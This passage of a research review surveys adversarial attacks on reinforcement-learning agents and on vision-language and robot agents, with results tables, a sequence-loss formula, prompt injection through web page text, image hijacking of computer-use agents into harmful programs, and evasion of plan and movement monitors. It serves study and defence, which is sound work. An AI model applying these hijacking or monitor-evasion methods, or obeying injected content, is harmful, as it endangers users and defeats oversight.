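| Learned attacker | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

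On Hopper and Walker2d, agents trained on the weak critic attack did worse under attack than agents trained ordinarily. The smoothness penalty, which discourages large changes in the action when the observation changes slightly, helped on every robot. Its benefit looks larger when the test attack is weak. The Ant agent trained with the penalty scored 4,662 under MAD, more than it scored with no attack, but 2,511 under the learned attacker.

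Zhang and colleagues train an agent against a learned attacker by updating the two in turn. They write that this training alone beat the smoothness penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their table the penalty did better on all four robots. The best results came from combining the two methods in an agent with memory.

Memory without such training gave little protection. Ordinary PPO agents with memory fell to 784 on Hopper, 1,259 on Walker2d, −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Memory may still weaken attacks that treat every frame separately, as it did in DreamerV3.

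### Training Atari agents to resist

Adversarial training can also stop an agent from learning its task. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) avoid this by using two networks. One learns Q-values from unaltered frames. The other, called the student, plays the game and learns to choose the same actions as the first when it sees adversarial versions of those frames. They trained agents with and without a one-step attack during play, then tested them against four-step PGD.

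| Agent | Disturbed in training? | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 33.0 → 0.0 | 222 → 3 |
| DQN | Yes | 21.7 → 22.5 | 220 → 45 |
| Student | No | 29.3 → 27.9 | 113 → 121 |
| Student | Yes | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 |

On Freeway, the one-step disturbance was enough to protect an ordinary DQN from four-step PGD, though it made the agent play worse when there was no attack. On Bank Heist, it preserved only a fifth of the score. Zhang and colleagues got worse results from DQNs trained with Behzadan and Munir's method. Under ten-step PGD, those agents' scores fell from 25.4 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,126 to 9 on Bank Heist.

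The extra six steps may not explain the difference, because the two studies also trained their agents differently, and Zhang and colleagues' undefended DQN scored almost six times as much on Bank Heist as the other study's. No experiment in either study changes only the number of steps against an agent trained on one-step attacks. For image classifiers, that comparison exposed the false robustness of one-step training.

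### Damage other than lost reward

An attacker may want something that the return does not measure. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) give the example of a taxi agent. Never picking up a passenger and never delivering one may reduce the agent's reward by the same amount, but an attacker may prefer one of these outcomes. Gross and colleagues measure an attack by how much it changes the probability of a stated event, such as a collision within 100 steps. Their attack applies the one-step method to one input feature at a time and picks the feature that changes this probability most.

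They consider resistance to this one-step attack only weak evidence that an agent is robust, since another method, such as Carlini and Wagner's, might find a perturbation that it misses. To rule that out, they list every action that any allowed perturbation of a feature could cause in each state. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities for such systems, then finds the worst combination of these actions.

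In one small example, the states are numbered from 0 to 4 and the attacker can change the number that the agent sees by 1. Without an attack, the agent never enters state 2. The worst attack makes it certain to enter state 2 just by showing it a 2 when it is in state 1. The method for finding this attack does not depend on gradients or on the number of steps, but it requires a complete model of the environment and must work through every state that the agent could reach under attack.

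## Do these attacks work on agents built from vision-language models?

Iterated attacks often work on these agents when the attacker has the model's parameters, but they are much less reliable against closed models. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it a written goal and repeatedly showing it a current screenshot or robot camera image.

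An Atari policy picks one of at most 18 actions, while a vision-language agent builds its output from tokens (words or pieces of words), each picked from a vocabulary of many thousands. An agent that uses a computer may output several lines of code to move the mouse and press keys. The output also depends on the written goal, which the attacker usually doesn't know.

Researchers call vision-language models adapted to control robots vision-language-action models. OpenVLA, a common target, produces seven tokens for each movement, one for each number in the command. π0, another robot model, generates continuous commands instead. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) points out that several attacks designed for OpenVLA's tokens therefore do not apply directly to π0.

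### The loss for a whole sequence

Huang and colleagues' attack on Atari agents lowers the probability of one preferred action. An attacker who wants a vision-language agent to carry out a particular instruction has to make a whole sequence of tokens likely. For an image x, a written goal u and target tokens y₁ to yₘ, the loss is

J = −[log p(y₁ | x, u) + log p(y₂ | x, u, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, u, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)].

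Each term is calculated as if the agent had already produced the earlier target tokens. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so one unlikely token makes the whole sequence unlikely. If each of 33 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the sequence has a probability of 3%. Increasing each token's probability to 0.99 raises that to 72%.

Having to produce several chosen tokens favours attacks with many steps. The gradient sums the contributions of all the tokens, and a pixel change that helps one token may hurt another. As a token becomes likely, its contribution shrinks, so later steps work mainly on the tokens that are still unlikely. A one-step attack can't adjust in this way, and on Inception v3 it rarely produced even one chosen label, which is like getting a single token right.

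### Computer-use agents

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that operate a Windows computer. The attacker knew the parameters of the agent's model, Llama 3.2 Vision, but could alter only one image covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social-media post. The target outputs were two harmful programs, 33 and 52 tokens long. The researchers used PGD within a max-norm limit, rounded the pixels to whole brightness levels after each step, and stopped when every target token had a probability above 99%.

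The table gives success rates when the agent samples tokens according to their probabilities. A success means that the output matched the target exactly.

| Optimised for | Steps | Success in the same situations | Success on new screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one screenshot | 600–3,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 12 requests and 12 screenshots | 20,000–28,000 | 90–93% | 75–90% |

The last figure also involves new requests. A few thousand steps were enough to control the output in one situation, but that perturbation depended on the exact screenshot. The more general version used eight request–screenshot pairs per step and 160,000 to 224,000 gradients in total, about as many as Carlini and Wagner's longest searches. Aichberger and colleagues did not try a one-step attack.

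They also tested whether the attack works when the agent sees the image partway through a task. The agent first had to open a browser and find the social-media site, so the model's input included a record of these earlier actions. With sampling, the attack succeeded on new screenshots 38–45% of the time.

An exact match is a strict measure of the output, but it doesn't show that the program ran successfully. *AgentHijack* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, such as a changed configuration file or a stopped service.

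### Web agents and closed models

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces 200 tasks for agents that use a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is another user of the site, for example a seller who wants the agent to choose their product. The attacker can change each pixel value in one image by up to 16 brightness levels, which affects less than 5% of the pixels on the page.

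Many of these agents use a small open model, the captioner, to describe each image for the main model. Wu and colleagues used PGD to perturb images so that the captioner would produce the attacker's text, which succeeded for 92% of captions. An agent based on GPT-4o, a closed model, then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, and one based on the older GPT-4V did so in 67%. The perturbation did not have to transfer to the closed model, because the captioner had already turned it into ordinary text.

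Without an open captioner, the attacker has to rely on transfer. Wu and colleagues optimised the image on four versions of CLIP to move its features towards a description the attacker chose and away from the original content. The attack succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% when it was given only the screenshot.

Several factors affected how well the images transferred. Images optimised against four CLIP models together made GPT-4V give the description the attacker wanted 71% of the time, compared with 9–31% for images optimised against just one. Optimising at a low resolution also helped, perhaps because there were fewer pixel values to overfit. In a simplified test with screenshots, the attack worked better when the altered image took up more of the screen and no text described the original image.

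Aichberger and colleagues optimised one adversarial image on three Llama models for about 74,000 steps. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on those models but failed on a fourth model from the same family. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who also found that such images did not transfer between vision-language models.

The two studies' results may conflict because their tasks differed. Wu and colleagues changed what the picture seemed to show, and different models may represent a red car or a cat in similar ways. Aichberger and colleagues needed the model to output an exact program, which probably depends more on the details of one model. The closed models in Wu and colleagues' tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the attacks' success rates may not apply to current models.

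Attacks meant to transfer between models still commonly use many steps. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) alters images that an agent stores in its long-term memory, using 1,000 iterated sign steps on three CLIP models. Each image takes 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics card. An attacker can also query the target itself. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes an attack on robot models that needs only their predicted actions.

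### One step or ten against a robot?

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared one-step and ten-step attacks on robot models at the same budgets. Each condition was tested on 600 episodes of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. The attacker knows the model's parameters and alters every camera image. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with budgets on the 0–255 scale.

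| Model | No attack | One-step, ε = 4 | Ten-step, ε = 4 | One-step, ε = 8 | Ten-step, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 83.8% | 35.2% | 83.5% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 55.8% | 49.8% |

On OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous commands, a ten-step attack did far more damage than a one-step attack. Raising the one-step budget to 32 lowered success only to 78.8%. Kurakin and colleagues found a similarly flat curve for Inception v3. On DeepThinkVLA, which generates reasoning text before it acts, the two attacks had almost the same effect, and their confidence intervals overlap.

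How Trinh and colleagues computed the attack may explain the small difference on DeepThinkVLA. They held the model's original reasoning text fixed while optimising the image, but the model then generated new reasoning from the altered image. The extra steps may have tuned the perturbation to text the model no longer produced. They did not test this, and a ten-step attack that accounted for the new text might do better.

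They attribute the large gap on OpenVLA-OFT to a curved loss rather than gradient masking, but their evidence is weak. They repeated both attacks with gradients averaged over slightly shifted images, and write that this narrowed the gap to 4 percentage points or less on three of the four groups of tasks. Their table shows that the gap there stayed at 57 to 84 points, and that each attack's result changed by at most 4 points. They also tried Square Attack, which left task success at 95.5%, but they allowed it only 100 queries, very few for a random search over an image. Curvature is still a plausible explanation, since ten ordinary gradient steps were enough to find harmful perturbations.

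The same pattern appeared on a second simulated benchmark with an ordinary OpenVLA model. On three tasks, the ten-step attack lowered success by an average of 17 points more than the one-step attack. On a fourth task, picking up a can, the robot succeeded 10% of the time without an attack, and the two attacks raised this by 28 and 33 points. Trinh and colleagues suggest the attacks disrupted the robot's usual mistake.

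### Attacking only part of the model

An attacker may not need access to the whole model. In Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, the attacker has access only to OpenVLA's vision encoder and the layer that passes its features to the language model. The attack, ADVLA, alters the image to make its features as different as possible from those of the original. Like MAD, it has to start from an image with random noise added.

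With a budget of 4 brightness levels per pixel and steps of one level, the robot failed 90.7% of its tasks after four steps per image and all of them after six. It failed 23.5% without an attack and about 25% with random noise. The comparison between four and six steps doesn't isolate the effect of extra gradients, because after a random start, four steps may be too few to bring every pixel to the edge of the budget. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack that uses the whole budget in one step.

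ADVLA takes about 0.06 seconds per step, so six steps take about 0.36 seconds per camera image. An attacker can avoid this delay by preparing a visible patch in advance. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) introduced such patches for OpenVLA. One of its methods, UADA, also made the robot fail every task in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but making a patch took about 15 hours.

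Part of a patch's effect comes from its mere presence. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that its patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 75 percentage points compared with undisturbed tasks, and by 53 points compared with a patch of random noise. The noise patch therefore accounted for about 22 points of the increase.

### Making a robot stop

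*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack meant to make a robot ignore its instructions and stop moving. The attack uses an image that raises the probability of a token that means "do nothing" or ends the output. The attacker knows the model but not the user's instruction, so the image has to work with instructions the attacker did not use to make it.

The table gives success rates for a budget of 4 and 100 steps.

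| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD with one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| PGD with 20 instructions | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| FreezeVLA | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Using 20 instructions raised the success rate on OpenVLA from 17% to 92% with the same number of steps, although each step needed gradients for all 20 instructions. More steps also helped, mostly up to about 200, but for one group of tasks 100 to 200 steps worked well. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on robot models, gives the same figures apart from rounding, so it may not be independent confirmation. It labels the third model π0-fast.

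### Why is text harder to attack with gradients?

An attacker can change a pixel by one brightness level and still have a valid image, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a gradient step on those numbers almost always produces numbers that don't match any token. The attacker can still use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help. But replacing a token changes the numbers too much for the gradient's linear approximation to be reliable, so the attacker has to test each promising replacement separately.

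FreezeVLA uses both kinds of search. To make its images work with more instructions, it first looks for wordings that resist the attack. It uses gradients to find an influential word, replaces it with a synonym, and keeps the change only if it doesn't make the robot more likely to stop. It then changes all the pixels at once with an ordinary sign step, without checking each one. The word search tends to lose the instruction's original meaning. In one example, "scale" became "weighing machine" and eventually "see cable car".

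The success of text attacks on robots varies widely between models. In *AttackVLA*, RoboGCG, which uses gradients to search for harmful text, made OpenVLA stop almost 80% of the time, but succeeded 6.9% of the time on SpatialVLA and never on π0-fast. An attacker who can add text to a web page doesn't need gradients. When Wu and colleagues wrote misleading instructions into a product description or post, a GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks.

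### Real robots and live websites

Trinh and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues tested robots only in simulation. Their attacks change the pixels after the camera has produced the image, which requires access to the robot's software. Trinh and colleagues warn that a robot's failure under such an attack does not show that a printed version of the attack would work.

A successful attack can stop working because a wrong movement may shift the camera and change the view. Wang and colleagues argue that an attack that stops the robot avoids this problem, since the view stays the same.

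In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a fixed patch from only the opening part of a robot's run. They report that it significantly reduced success both in simulation and on real robots. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) instead used a solid object, a textured sphere 3 cm across, which reduced the average success of two robot models by 31 to 40 points over 13 tasks.

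The tests on websites also leave out some obstacles. Wu and colleagues started each task on a page with the altered image, and used only tasks that a strong agent could complete without an attack. This setup measures how often the image works once the agent sees it, but not how often an agent would come across it. Aichberger and colleagues assumed that the altered post would appear first in the feed, and added the image directly to the screenshots. A real site might compress or resize the image, and Aichberger and colleagues list recompression as a possible defence.

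### Defences

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against the captioner attack, which succeeded in 31% of tasks. Telling GPT-4o to trust images over captions and ignore suspicious instructions did not help. Paraphrasing the captions lowered the success rate to 27.5%. Having GPT-4o check each caption against its image lowered the rate almost to zero, but required many more calls to the model. An attacker could also target this check with the CLIP attack, which controlled 38% of GPT-4o's own captions.

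Adding an evaluator that judged each of the agent's attempts and could ask for another lowered the attack's success rate from 31% to 25%. But when the evaluator also saw the attacked captions, the rate rose to 36%, partly because the evaluator rejected some correct attempts and gave the agent harmful advice.

Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that compares DeepThinkVLA's written plan with its instruction. They measured it by AUC, the chance that the monitor rates an attacked episode as more suspicious than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.996 when the attacker replaced the object named in the plan, but 0.493 when the attacker also put the original name back in. One-step image attacks were hard to detect even without such evasion, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.69.

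They then added a check for unusual movements. On two groups of tasks, the combined monitor detected ten-step image attacks with an AUC of about 0.9. When the attack also tried to keep the movements normal, the AUC fell to 0.67 on one group and 0.79 on the other. Trinh and colleagues emphasise that the monitor never increased the number of completed tasks, which it could not do because it only stops the robot. It might still prevent damage, but they did not measure this.

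Other defences change the model or use information that the attacker cannot alter through the camera. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* trains the vision encoder on adversarial examples. This made OpenVLA more resistant to patches, while failures on tasks without an attack rose by only 1.6%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* compares the camera image with the robot's internal measurements of its position. Its tests cover four types of patch, an image of a second robot arm, and attacks designed to evade the defence.
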